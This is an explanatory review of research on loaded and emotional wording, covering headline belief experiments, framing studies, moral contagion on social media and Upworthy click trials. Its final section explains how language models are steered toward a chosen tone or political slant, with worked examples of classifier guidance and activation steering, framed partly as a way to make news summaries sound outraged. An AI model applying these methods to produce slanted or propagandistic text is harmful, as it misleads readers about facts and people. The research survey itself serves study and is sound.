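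A simpler explanation for the first two experiments is that the openers had gone by the second session, so participants were rating a different, more sober headline. If "Shocking!" makes a headline look less reliable only while it is on the page, belief would recover once it was removed, without any change in memory. Repetition may also help, because people tend to believe a headline more when they have seen it before. But repetition should raise belief in the plain headlines too, so the useful comparison is between the two groups at the second session.

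Two later experiments make the simple explanation less likely. In one, participants read a short article under a plain or a sensational title. The sensational title lowered belief at first, even though the article explained the claim, and belief rose over the next two weeks. In the other, some participants were shown their original title again at the second session, including the sensational word. Their belief had still increased, so removing the word can't explain the increase.

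The result is also hard to explain by the sleeper effect. If people had merely forgotten why they doubted the claim, reminding them should have restored some of the doubt. Perhaps the claim had become so familiar that the word no longer had much effect, or perhaps the sensational title made the content more memorable. Zhou and colleagues do not determine whether the doubt fades or people remember the content better.

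The last experiment found the same fall and rise in beliefs that were relevant to the article's topic but absent from its headline. Across all five experiments, both the immediate fall and the later rise were medium-sized.

It matters whether belief in the sensational version eventually exceeds belief in the plain one or only catches up with it. In a study of how persuasion persists, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues separate several patterns that people easily confuse. In a true sleeper effect, a message persuades people more after a delay than it did at first. In a "relative" sleeper effect, a message from a trusted source loses influence over time while one from a distrusted source starts lower and stays roughly level, so the gap closes without anybody becoming more persuaded. In a "nonpersisting boomerang", a message at first pushes people away from its position, but this effect wears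 off.

The headline experiments found an actual rise in belief, so the relative version does not describe them. But the rise could still be a boomerang effect wearing off. Petrova reports that belief rebounded and that the initial suppression "evaporated", which fits catching up, and gives no comparison showing that the sensational headlines ended ahead. The evidence therefore supports a temporary penalty for sensational wording, but it doesn't establish that such wording builds extra belief in the long run, despite Petrova's title.

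Zhou and colleagues used only true information for ethical reasons, so the early doubt in their experiments was a mistake, and the later rise corrected it. If the same recovery happened with false headlines, readers would lose the protection of their early doubt. That seems likely enough, but these experiments did not test it, and they covered only health news.

### Wording that does shift judgement

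Other experiments have found that a single word can shift people's judgement towards what the word implies. In the most famous, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted" each other. Only nine students answered each version of the question.

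The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The cars' real speed affected the estimates much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' average estimate was 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph and 36.1 for one of the two at 40. They had very little idea how fast the cars were going, so the verb could easily influence their estimates.

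Loftus and Palmer realized that the verb might have changed only the students' answers, not their memories. A student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph might choose 40 on hearing "smashed" without remembering the crash any differently. So they showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

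The students' speed estimates did not fully explain the difference in how many reported broken glass. Among students who had guessed between 6 and 10 mph, 27 per cent of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9 per cent of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the word had merged with the memory of the film. Later critics replied that students who barely remembered the film could have relied on the verb as their only hint, even a week later.

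Other researchers have tried to repeat these results, with mixed success. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording affects thought, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) cite several attempts and consider the inconsistency a bigger problem than the dispute over memory. The original samples were small, and the difference in estimated speed in the second experiment (10.46 against 8.00 mph) was only just statistically significant. The experiment is weak evidence of how strongly words affect people, though textbooks often treat it as strong.

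"Smashed" isn't a purely loaded word. Loftus and Palmer noted that the two verbs may specify different speeds and consequences. A student who hears an experimenter say the cars smashed into each other has learned something about the crash, or has good reason to think so. The word is closer to "massive" or "illegal" in the library example than to "shameful".

In experiments described by Flusberg and colleagues, Rucker and colleagues (2019) tested whether the label used for people living in the United States without authorisation affects American attitudes towards them. Each participant saw one of five labels and then rated the group from cold to warm. Those who saw "illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented aliens" gave colder ratings than those who saw "undocumented immigrants" or "noncitizens".

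"Illegal" makes a claim about the law, so some of these comparisons change the factual content as well as the emotional charge. "Undocumented aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" are a much better pair, since they differ only in a noun and most readers would take them to refer to the same people. The colder rating for "aliens" is therefore fairly good evidence that a word's charge can affect an attitude. However, the instructions asked participants for their thoughts about "the term", followed by the label, so some may have rated the phrase rather than the people.

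In a classic comparison, the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, has asked different random samples about spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor" since the 1980s. Far more people consistently want higher spending when the wording is "assistance to the poor". But emotional charge isn't the only difference between the wordings. "Welfare" brings particular government programmes to mind, while "assistance to the poor" could include school meals or a charity's soup kitchen. "Death tax" and "estate tax" have a similar problem. Both refer to an American tax that falls only on large estates, but "death tax" sounds like something every family will pay. A person who turned against the tax on hearing "death tax" might have been misled about who pays.

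Some pairs avoid this problem because the two versions are equivalent by arithmetic or logic. People rate ground beef as leaner-tasting and higher in quality when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat", and Flusberg and colleagues report that the preference remains after people taste the beef. Inbar and Evers (2022) found that participants rated both items lower after reading "B is worse than A" than after reading "A is better than B".

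Wording can affect what readers conclude even when it has no emotional charge. Chestnut and Markman (2018) gave people a press release about a real study in which girls and boys had scored equally well in mathematics. Some versions began with the statement that girls do just as well as boys, and others that boys do just as well as girls. Apparently because of the word order, participants tended to conclude that the group named second, the standard of comparison, had more natural talent. The bias disappeared when the sentence read "girls and boys do equally well".

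Most of these effects are modest. In a meta-analysis that Flusberg and colleagues cite, describing something by its good or bad attribute, as with the beef, had a correlation of about 0.25 with people's attitudes. Two other meta-analyses found that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.09. Published averages can also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. One analysis of framing in moral judgement found an average difference of half a standard deviation, which fell to 0.22 after correction for this bias.

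### Conspicuous emotion and unnoticed labels

Emotional wording makes people believe a headline less, while a label such as "aliens" makes them colder towards a group, possibly because readers notice the emotional wording but not the label. "Shocking!" is plainly an attempt to get a reaction, and readers who see that can discount it. Someone busy answering a survey question may accept a label in it without seeing it as an attempt to influence them. "Smashed" was also easy to miss, because Loftus and Palmer asked about the speed and took the smash for granted.

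This is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied how noticeable a charged word was while keeping its charge and the facts the same. A study by Hart (2021), cited by Flusberg and colleagues, comes closest to testing it. Readers' attitudes became more favourable to immigration after they read a far-right message against it that was full of violent and dehumanising metaphors. An overdone attack can evidently backfire on attitudes as well as belief. But extreme metaphors, besides being more noticeable than mild labels, may also disgust readers or reveal the writer's politics.

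Phillips and colleagues asked participants whether a claim was true, while the studies of labels measured how people felt about a group. A reader of "heartless council bans innocent children" might doubt that the ban exists and still think slightly less of the council. The change in opinion could matter more for propaganda, because the facts in a slanted report are often true and the writer wants to influence how readers judge them.

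PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on an experiment in which Baum and Abdel Rahman showed participants emotional and neutral headlines about people, along with the logos of German news sites. Participants judged the people in line with the emotional headlines even when they considered the source untrustworthy. However, Phillips and colleagues count this among earlier work that did not keep the factual claims constant, and it is reasonable to think worse of someone after reading that they did something bad. The experiment shows that distrusting a source may not stop readers from judging a person by the story, but whether the same is true of distrusting a word remains unknown.

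Flusberg and colleagues see framing effects as mostly a sensible response to messages that convey different information, which would explain much of the contrast without assuming that readers miss anything. A speaker who chooses "25% fat" is usually hinting that the fat matters, and a listener who takes the hint is not being fooled. Likewise, a reader who distrusts "Shocking!" has drawn a sensible conclusion about the publisher. On this account, words can strengthen or weaken belief depending on what they suggest about the speaker and the subject, and whether readers notice the wording is only part of the explanation.

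An experiment could separate these explanations by testing versions of the same report with plain wording, a subtle label or a conspicuous emotional phrase. It would need to ask each reader whether the report is true, what they think of the people in it, and whether they noticed the wording. Until someone runs this experiment, the headline studies can't rule out that loaded language lowers trust in a report and still worsens readers' opinion of the people it targets.

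### Teaching readers to notice emotional manipulation

In psychological inoculation, named after vaccination, people see a harmless example of a manipulative technique and an explanation of how it works, so that they will recognise the technique later. One common version warns that emotional language can distract readers from the evidence. Google has shown millions of users "emotional inoculation" videos of this sort.

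Such a video might help people recognise manipulation without helping them tell true claims from false ones. This matters because true reports contain emotional words too. According to Phillips and colleagues, trials that Pennycook and colleagues published in 2023 found that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people tell true claims from false ones only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether a claim is true. Study 1c reuses the control group from one of these trials.

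Phillips and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure that is also an objection to the whole approach. Their participants already treated emotional wording as a reason for doubt without any training, so a video that teaches this has little to add. They don't think about accuracy while scrolling, and the prompt reminds them to. A video that makes people warier of emotional language might also make them distrust true reports. In Study 1c, emotional wording had already reduced belief in true headlines.

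The case is plausible but incomplete. Everyone in the headline studies had to rate truth or accuracy, which is something of an accuracy prompt, so their scepticism shows that people can be sceptical when asked to judge a headline. The dispute is over whether they are sceptical unprompted. The 2023 result is evidence that the videos in those trials did not make suspicion automatic, which a supporter could argue is the aim of the training.

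Inoculation has done better in other settings. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports benefits across three studies and analyses the ability to identify truthfulness and manipulativeness separately. But vaccine misinformation has features besides charged words that a trained reader could notice, so better resistance to it need not come from noticing the wording.

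The objection that readers already discount emotion also applies only to the kind of wording used in the headline studies. Those studies give no evidence that people discount "aliens" in a survey question, or a verb that makes a crash sound faster. Training might be more useful for words like these, which readers are less likely to notice unaided, but it would be harder to design. People can learn from a video to be suspicious of "Shocking!", but they have to think of other words the writer could have used to see what "aliens" adds.

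## Field data on clicks and sharing

Unlike the headline experiments, data from social media platforms record whether people actually read, like or share a post. Researchers can use millions of these decisions to check whether posts with charged words spread further. The data are hard to interpret because charged posts also differ from calm ones in their authors, topics and timing.

### Counting words and reading the ratios

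Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing word lists, one moral and one emotional. They classed words only on the moral list, such as "duty", as distinctly moral, and words only on the emotional list, such as "fear", as distinctly emotional. They classed the 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. A program then counted each kind of word in every tweet.

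Moral-emotional words only partly overlap with loaded language. The examples that Brady and colleagues published include "fight", "war", "kill" and "protest" (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). A tweet that accurately reports a killing therefore scores the same as one that adds an insult.

The results come as incidence rate ratios. The ratio is the number by which the expected count of shares is multiplied for each extra word, when other measured features of the post stay the same:

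expected shares with n extra words = expected shares without them × ratioⁿ

A ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.20 means 20 per cent more shares for each extra word, and 0.90 means 10 per cent fewer. The effect compounds, so at a ratio of 1.12, three extra words multiply expected shares by 1.12 × 1.12 × 1.12, or about 1.40, which would raise 50 expected shares to 70. These ratios are averages over very uneven data. On each of the three topics, at least 70 per cent of the tweets got no retweets, while a few spread very widely.

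### Moral contagion and its critics

Brady and colleagues found that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, averaged over the three topics, an effect they called moral contagion. The figure controls for the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video. The association was weaker for distinctly emotional words, with each additional word associated with no increase in retweets for gun control, 15 per cent more for same-sex marriage and 8 per cent more for climate change.

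Whether praise or condemnation spread further depended on the topic. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 per cent more retweets and each negative one with 13 per cent fewer. In tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31 per cent more retweets, and positive words made no clear difference. Opinion on Twitter mostly favoured same-sex marriage at the time, so people may have been passing on sentiment they already held. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also increased retweets more among users on the tweeter's political side than among those on the other. That would limit the value of such words to a propagandist who wants to reach opponents.

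Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets and found a positive relationship in only two.

| Topic | Source | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Brady and colleagues, 2017 | 102,328 | 1.19 (1.14–1.23) |
| Same-sex marriage | Brady and colleagues, 2017 | 47,373 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
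| Climate change | Brady and colleagues, 2017 | 413,611 | 1.24 (1.22–1.27) |
| COVID-19 | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 172,697 | 1.15 (1.11–1.18) |
| #MeToo | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 151,035 | 0.91 (0.88–0.95) |
| Mueller report | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 39,068 | 1.28 (1.16–1.42) |
| 2016 US election | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 8,233 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |
| Brexit result | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 5,660 | 0.89 (0.72–1.13) |
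| Women's March | Burton and colleagues, 2021 | 3,778 | 1.01 (0.77–1.38) |

The last six ratios are not adjusted for factors such as followers and links, because four of the collections lacked that information. When Burton and colleagues adjusted for these factors, the ratio fell from 1.15 to 1.01 for the COVID-19 tweets but barely changed for the Mueller report.

Some of the failed replications are weaker evidence against the original finding than they seem. The Women's March collection is so small that its interval includes both a sizeable fall and the original 20 per cent rise. The election collection contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it reveals little about what helps an ordinary tweet to spread. The #MeToo collection is stronger evidence against the finding, because it is large and shows a clear fall.

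Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. A higher count of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five, the count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, so the count may partly reflect length. The number of moral-emotional words could likewise reflect something else, and a large sample does not rule this out.

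The results also depended on choices that researchers could reasonably make differently, such as which features to adjust for and whether to drop the most-shared tweets. Across 40 versions of the COVID-19 analysis, the median ratio was about 1.20, but the version closest to the original study gave 1.01.

People also tend to follow others who share their values. In *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* (2019), an earlier version of their critique, Burton and colleagues point out that a moralised tweet might spread among like-minded users because they already agree with it. Retweet counts alone cannot show whether a tweet spread for this reason or because of its wording.

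### The 2025 replication and the problem of measurement

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, responded with a preregistered replication, meaning that they fixed the analysis before looking at the results. In 849,266 new messages the ratio was 1.15. They also pooled every available test of moral contagion, which came to 27 studies by five independent laboratories and 4.8 million messages. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry on the original paper in an online atlas of replications, gives the published pooled ratio as 1.13, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.06 to 1.20. (An earlier version of the paper had 1.12, which some indexes still show.)

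The pooled result makes it hard to dismiss moral contagion as a fluke of three topics, although the relationship is weaker than the 2017 paper suggested. The result does not establish that moral-emotional words cause sharing. If popular or angry authors use more of these words, they probably do so in most collections, so adding collections would reproduce the pattern without explaining it. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the analysis with the best result, but Burton and colleagues had already objected that an analysis chosen in advance is still only one of many defensible ones.

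Word lists are also a crude measure. Burton and colleagues checked them against people's judgements of whether tweets expressed moral views. The lists did well on #MeToo tweets, but on a collection of hate speech they were hardly better than guessing. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) therefore compared word lists with language models on the nine collections in the table, in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a research note on unfinished work at Oxford. When they used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge moral content, seven of the nine collections showed a positive relationship. The ratios were often very large, at 3.35 for COVID-19 and 3.33 for the Mueller report. For #MeToo the ratio rose from 0.91 to 1.92, reversing the result that fit the theory worst.

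These ratios describe moral content as the model labeled it, whereas 1.13 estimates the effect of one more moral-emotional word, so they do not measure the same quantity. Another problem with the comparison is that the note's word-list column seems to mix two measures. Five of its figures are identical to those that Burton and colleagues reported for moral-emotional words, while the three for the 2017 topics match the original figures for distinctly moral words.

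Still, a better measure should find a stronger relationship, because random errors in measuring a feature usually make its relationship with anything else look weaker. But the model was only slightly better than the word lists at recognising moral content, with an accuracy of 0.72 against 0.68 to 0.70, and it was worse than most of them at naming the kind of moral concern involved. An improvement that small seems unlikely to raise 1.15 to 3.35 by itself. The model's scores may also reflect other things that make people share a post, such as a clear opinion.

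Moral contagion probably varies with the subject and the speaker. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found that on Chinese social media, moral-emotional words spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem, and less when the topic was how institutions are run. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did. Negative words also don't always spread better than positive ones. In tweets about COVID-19 research papers, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* (2022) found 7.5 per cent more retweets for each positive emotional word and no clear difference for negative ones.

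### The Upworthy headline trials

Upworthy was an American website that became hugely popular in 2013 through clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, and its software showed each visitor one at random and recorded whether they clicked. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and nearly 2.8 million clicks.

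In an Upworthy headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent, even though the site presented itself as a source of positive news. Readers clicked on a headline only 1.39 per cent of the times it appeared, so one negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. A small site would not notice the difference, but it matters to a site with hundreds of millions of views.

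The trials support a causal claim better than the Twitter data do because visitors were shown headlines at random. A tweet with "hate" in it may spread because its author is famous, or because it appeared on the day of a big news event. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Twitter in which the author's characteristics and past success accounted for essentially everything the best model could predict about a tweet's popularity. In a headline trial, every version runs with the same article at the same time, so if one version reliably gets more clicks, the headline is the reason.

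Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so the trials don't show which part of a headline affected clicks. In one trial, the click rate was highest (0.92 per cent) when Upworthy asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and lowest (0.21 per cent) when it asked for 12 minutes of their time to support the troops. "Raped" counts as a negative word, but it also tells the reader what the story is about, which is unclear from the other headline. The most common negative words in the trials were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are closer to pure evaluation, but editors who used them probably changed other parts of the headline too. The trials are therefore strong evidence that wording affects clicks, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding "shameful" to an otherwise identical sentence.

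The word counts also contain mistakes. One published example marks "kind" as a positive word in a headline that called a question "kind of important". Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other word lists, so these mistakes probably don't explain the main finding.

The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) later announced a more worrying problem, a fault in the website's caching that had probably spoiled the random assignment between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. *About the archive* puts the affected share at 22 per cent of tests. The archive's team worked with researchers from six published studies and found that the fault had not materially changed any earlier finding, but it advises against using tests from those months for causal research.

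Clicks and shares are associated with different words. On Upworthy, sad words slightly increased clicks, fearful words reduced them, and angry words made no clear difference. In the 2017 Twitter data, sadness was associated with 27 per cent fewer retweets. Moral words reduced clicks on Upworthy and made negative words less effective at attracting them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private, out of interest, but share in public, where they also want to show which side they are on. This is plausible, but the contrast also fits the sceptics' view that moral words never caused the extra retweets. The two platforms had different users, and the studies used different word lists, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

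### Attention and belief

Phillips and colleagues followed their headline experiments with a study of Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users attach these notes to posts they think need correction or context, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The researchers took 58,358 notes on 33,591 posts from 2021 to 2023 and used a language model to estimate what percentage of each text was emotionally positive or negative.

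Emotional notes got worse ratings. As negative language rose from about 7 to 60 per cent of a note, the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Positive language was also associated with lower ratings, but less strongly. Emotional posts, by contrast, got more likes and retweets. As negative language rose from about 2 to 87 per cent of a post, expected likes rose 15 per cent, from 12,185 to 14,057, and expected retweets rose 34 per cent, from 2,281 to 3,047. Positive language was also associated with more likes and retweets.

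The study suggests that attention and credibility can move in opposite directions, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the ratings are of notes and the likes are of posts. Notes are supposed to be sober corrections, so raters may mark down an emotional note for its tone without believing it any less. The comparison is also correlational, and it includes only posts that had already attracted a note.

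Among the same posts, those with more negative language got more likes and retweets. Note writers were also slightly more likely to call them misleading, but the difference between the calmest and the most negative posts was only roughly 3 to 4 per cent, and people who write corrections are not typical readers. The paired headlines are still better evidence that charged wording reduces belief. None of these studies randomised the wording of a post and then measured both sharing and belief.

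Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion for other reasons too. Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that people often share posts they would not believe if they considered their accuracy. People also share things to mock or condemn them. Even people who agree with a post may not act on it. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions, in which outrage drew attention but did not always bring signatures.

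Charged wording may still benefit a propagandist even if a smaller share of readers believe it. Suppose a plain post reaches 1,000 people and 30 per cent of them believe it, which makes 300 believers. Suppose one moral-emotional word really does increase the post's reach by 13 per cent but cuts the share who believe it by a tenth, to 27 per cent. The post now reaches 1,130 people and convinces 305. The number of believers has hardly changed, but the number who saw the post and did not believe it has risen from 700 to 825. That would hurt a newspaper that depends on its reputation, but it might not matter to someone running an anonymous account that can be replaced next week.

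## How a language model's word choice is steered

Controllable generation methods make a language model's output show a chosen property, such as an angry tone or a political slant, while keeping to a given content. They all raise the probability of some words and lower that of others. Researchers developed most of these methods for harmless purposes, such as preventing insults or making a chatbot sound more sympathetic, but the same methods can make a news summary sound outraged.

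There are four main families:

| Family | Where the control acts | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text that the model reads | The ability to send a message |
| Fine-tuning and control codes | The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training | The weights or a training service, plus example texts |
| Guidance by a classifier | The probabilities of the next word | Those probabilities, or in the earliest version the whole model |
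| Activation steering | The model's internal state as it writes | A copy of the whole model |

### Instructions

Most people steer a model by telling it what they want, which affects its internal representations as well as its output. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then examined how it represented 10,000 common English words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and representations consistent with the persona formed in the second half.

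Models don't always fully comply with instructions to slant their writing. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarise 1,000 news articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro, itself one of the nine, then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. Grok 4 complied most, with 95 per cent of its left-leaning summaries labelled left and 83 per cent of its right-leaning ones labelled right. The figures were 89 and 61 per cent for GPT-5, and 12 and 7 per cent for the small open model Qwen 3 14B. Most of the misses were labelled centre.

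Cautious safety training may keep models near the centre, as Kennedy and colleagues suggest, but a small model may also just be worse at writing in a requested style. In a separate test, the nine models labelled 12,000 published articles, and all the commercial ones, including Gemini, chose "centre" too often. Gemini also judged the summaries, so it probably missed some real slant there too. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages, since the same judge scored them all. A summary can also be labelled "left" for its choice of facts, even if it contains no loaded words.

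### Fine-tuning and control codes

Fine-tuning on texts in the desired tone changes the model so that it writes in that tone without an instruction. Developers can also fine-tune a model to make it less likely to write propaganda.

Word choice can also be steered with control codes, which are labels for a text's source or tone. Every training text begins with a code, and a user later types the same code at the start of a new text to get similar writing. CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, had more than 50 codes.

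The main weakness of training a model on examples of a tone is that it learns everything the examples have in common, including their subject. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned a model on positive and negative film reviews. It controlled the sentiment of film reviews well, but given any other opening, it generally steered the text toward a film review. CTRL, which had learned about sentiment from Amazon reviews, had difficulty controlling the tone of passages from books. A model fine-tuned on furious columns about one government might well mention that government in stories about other subjects. Each new tone also needs new examples and more training.

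### Guidance by a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as angry and calm. Between 2019 and 2021 several teams used small classifiers to guide a large model one word at a time, without retraining it. Chat models that follow plain instructions have made this less necessary, but the arithmetic is still the clearest illustration of how steering for tone can affect facts. Krause and colleagues used a rule of this form:

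p(word | tone) ∝ p(word) × p(tone | word)^w

Here p(word) is the large model's probability for the word, p(tone | word) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text has the desired tone if that word comes next, and w is the strength of the control. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. At w = 1 the rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Krause and colleagues set w above 1, which exaggerates the tone.

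Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The mayor apologised for the ___ quarrel at the council meeting", and an operator wants an angry tone. For simplicity, there are only three candidates:

| Word | Model's probability | Tone score | Result at w = 1 | Result at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| violent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| savage | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.62 |

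At w = 1, multiplying each probability by its tone score gives 0.03, 0.12 and 0.09, and dividing each product by their total, 0.24, gives the results in the table. At w = 2, the tone scores are squared first, so the products are 0.0015, 0.048 and 0.081. After dividing by their total, the probability of "savage" is about 60%, up from 10% before steering, and the probability of "recent" is only about 1%.

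The formula doesn't depend on whether the quarrel was violent. If two councillors only raised their voices, "violent" could mislead a reader into thinking they came to blows. The word still becomes the most likely choice at w = 1, because the classifier associates it with anger. The large model offers some protection, since it should give "violent" a low probability when its input is a full account of a peaceful meeting. A high enough w can override that low probability.

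Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM, the first well-known system of this type, in *Plug and Play Language Models*. It starts from the same equation with w = 1 but applies it indirectly. Before each word, the software calculates which small changes to the model's internal state would make the desired tone more likely, and makes them. It also pulls the output back towards what the unmodified model would write, because otherwise the text quickly becomes unrealistic. The classifier can be as simple as a list of words.

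In one of PPLM's published examples, the system continues the words "The potato" in a negative tone. The output describes the potato as "a pretty bad idea" and includes the words "it can even kill you". The system was steered only toward a negative tone, but it produced that tone by making false claims about food.

PPLM needed access to the whole model and was slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 for the same model without guidance. Their own system, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds. GeDi uses a small model that can write in either the desired tone or the opposite one, and scores each word by comparing its probability in the two modes. A word like "cinematic" is common in both good and bad film reviews, so it gets no advantage. GeDi could therefore control the tone of other kinds of text even though its small model was trained on film reviews.

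Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models, an "expert" trained on the desired tone and an "anti-expert" trained on the opposite. Their rule multiplies the large model's probability by a ratio:

p(word | tone) ∝ p(word) × (p(word | expert) ÷ p(word | anti-expert))^α

Unlike a tone score, which cannot exceed 1, this ratio has no upper limit, so it can steer word choice much more strongly. If the tone scores in the table came from comparing two equally weighted models on this one word, they would correspond to ratios of about 0.05, 0.67 and 9. At α = 1, "savage" would then have a probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.375 under the earlier rule.

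Liu and colleagues tested the method on openings that GPT-2, a language model, continued with positive text about half the time. Positive guidance raised that share to 94 per cent, and negative guidance lowered it to 4 per cent. Guidance was less effective when the opening already had a strong tone. Negative guidance made about 64 per cent of continuations negative after openings that invited positive text, but positive guidance made only 36 per cent positive after openings that invited negative text. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive passage negative than the reverse. The guided text was also less natural and harder for another language model to predict.

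The method needs only output probabilities, so it also worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, which returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. It would not work on a service that returns only finished text. Liu and colleagues designed it partly to reduce abuse, but acknowledge that the same technology could generate hateful text.

### Activation steering

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which make up the model's internal state. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. Researchers run many example texts through the model, average the activations for the target tone, and subtract the average for other tones. They then add a multiple of the difference as the model writes:

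direction = average state for target tone − average state for other tones

new state = old state + strength × direction

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average state is (2, 5) for angry texts and (1, 1) for the others, the direction is the difference, (1, 4). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes a state of (3, 3) to (3.5, 5). The layers above then calculate word probabilities from the altered state.

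An early steering method, from 2023, used the difference between opposite prompts such as "love" and "hate". Until recently, researchers judged such methods mainly with other programs. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate texts that a version of Llama 3 had written at eight strengths of steering. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived fear rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at the highest strength, and disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86. Anger reached only 3.10, and surprise did not increase.

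Readers understood the texts well at moderate steering strengths, but less well at higher ones. The emotions were also hard to separate, and texts steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sad as well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which text steered towards joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while text steered towards anger scored 2.43 and was full of profanity. Incoherent text is of little use as propaganda, so a higher emotion score is weak evidence that the writing is persuasive.

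Steering is also unreliable from one input to the next. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the intended effect on average with all seven types of prompt they tried, but individual results varied widely and often went the opposite way. Steering worked better when the examples of the target behaviour differed from the other examples in a consistent direction. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), describes earlier tests on two models, in which behaviours that were hard to steer in one tended to be hard to steer in the other. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the behaviour and the examples than from the model.

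Part of the difficulty may be that models don't represent sentiment along a single direction. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 invented events in several tones and for several audiences. In three models, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative versions pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience. But for a typical pair of sentences, that shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the difference, measured by its squared length. Much of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

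Instructions are still the better tool for most users. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models express a chosen concept. Instructions did best on average, followed closely by fine-tuning, and only one activation method came near them. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features that researchers can turn up or down, were among the methods that did badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to one common form of fine-tuning if researchers use examples to help select and label the features. Activation steering does have the advantage that users can set its strength as a number instead of relying on phrases such as "slightly angrier".

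### Checking that the content is preserved

Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter under which "the facts stay the same", but their experiment did not test this. They asked the model to write new texts, such as a comment on a customer's review of a business, and asked readers about emotion and clarity. Testing whether the facts stay the same would require having the model rewrite an existing text and comparing the two versions.

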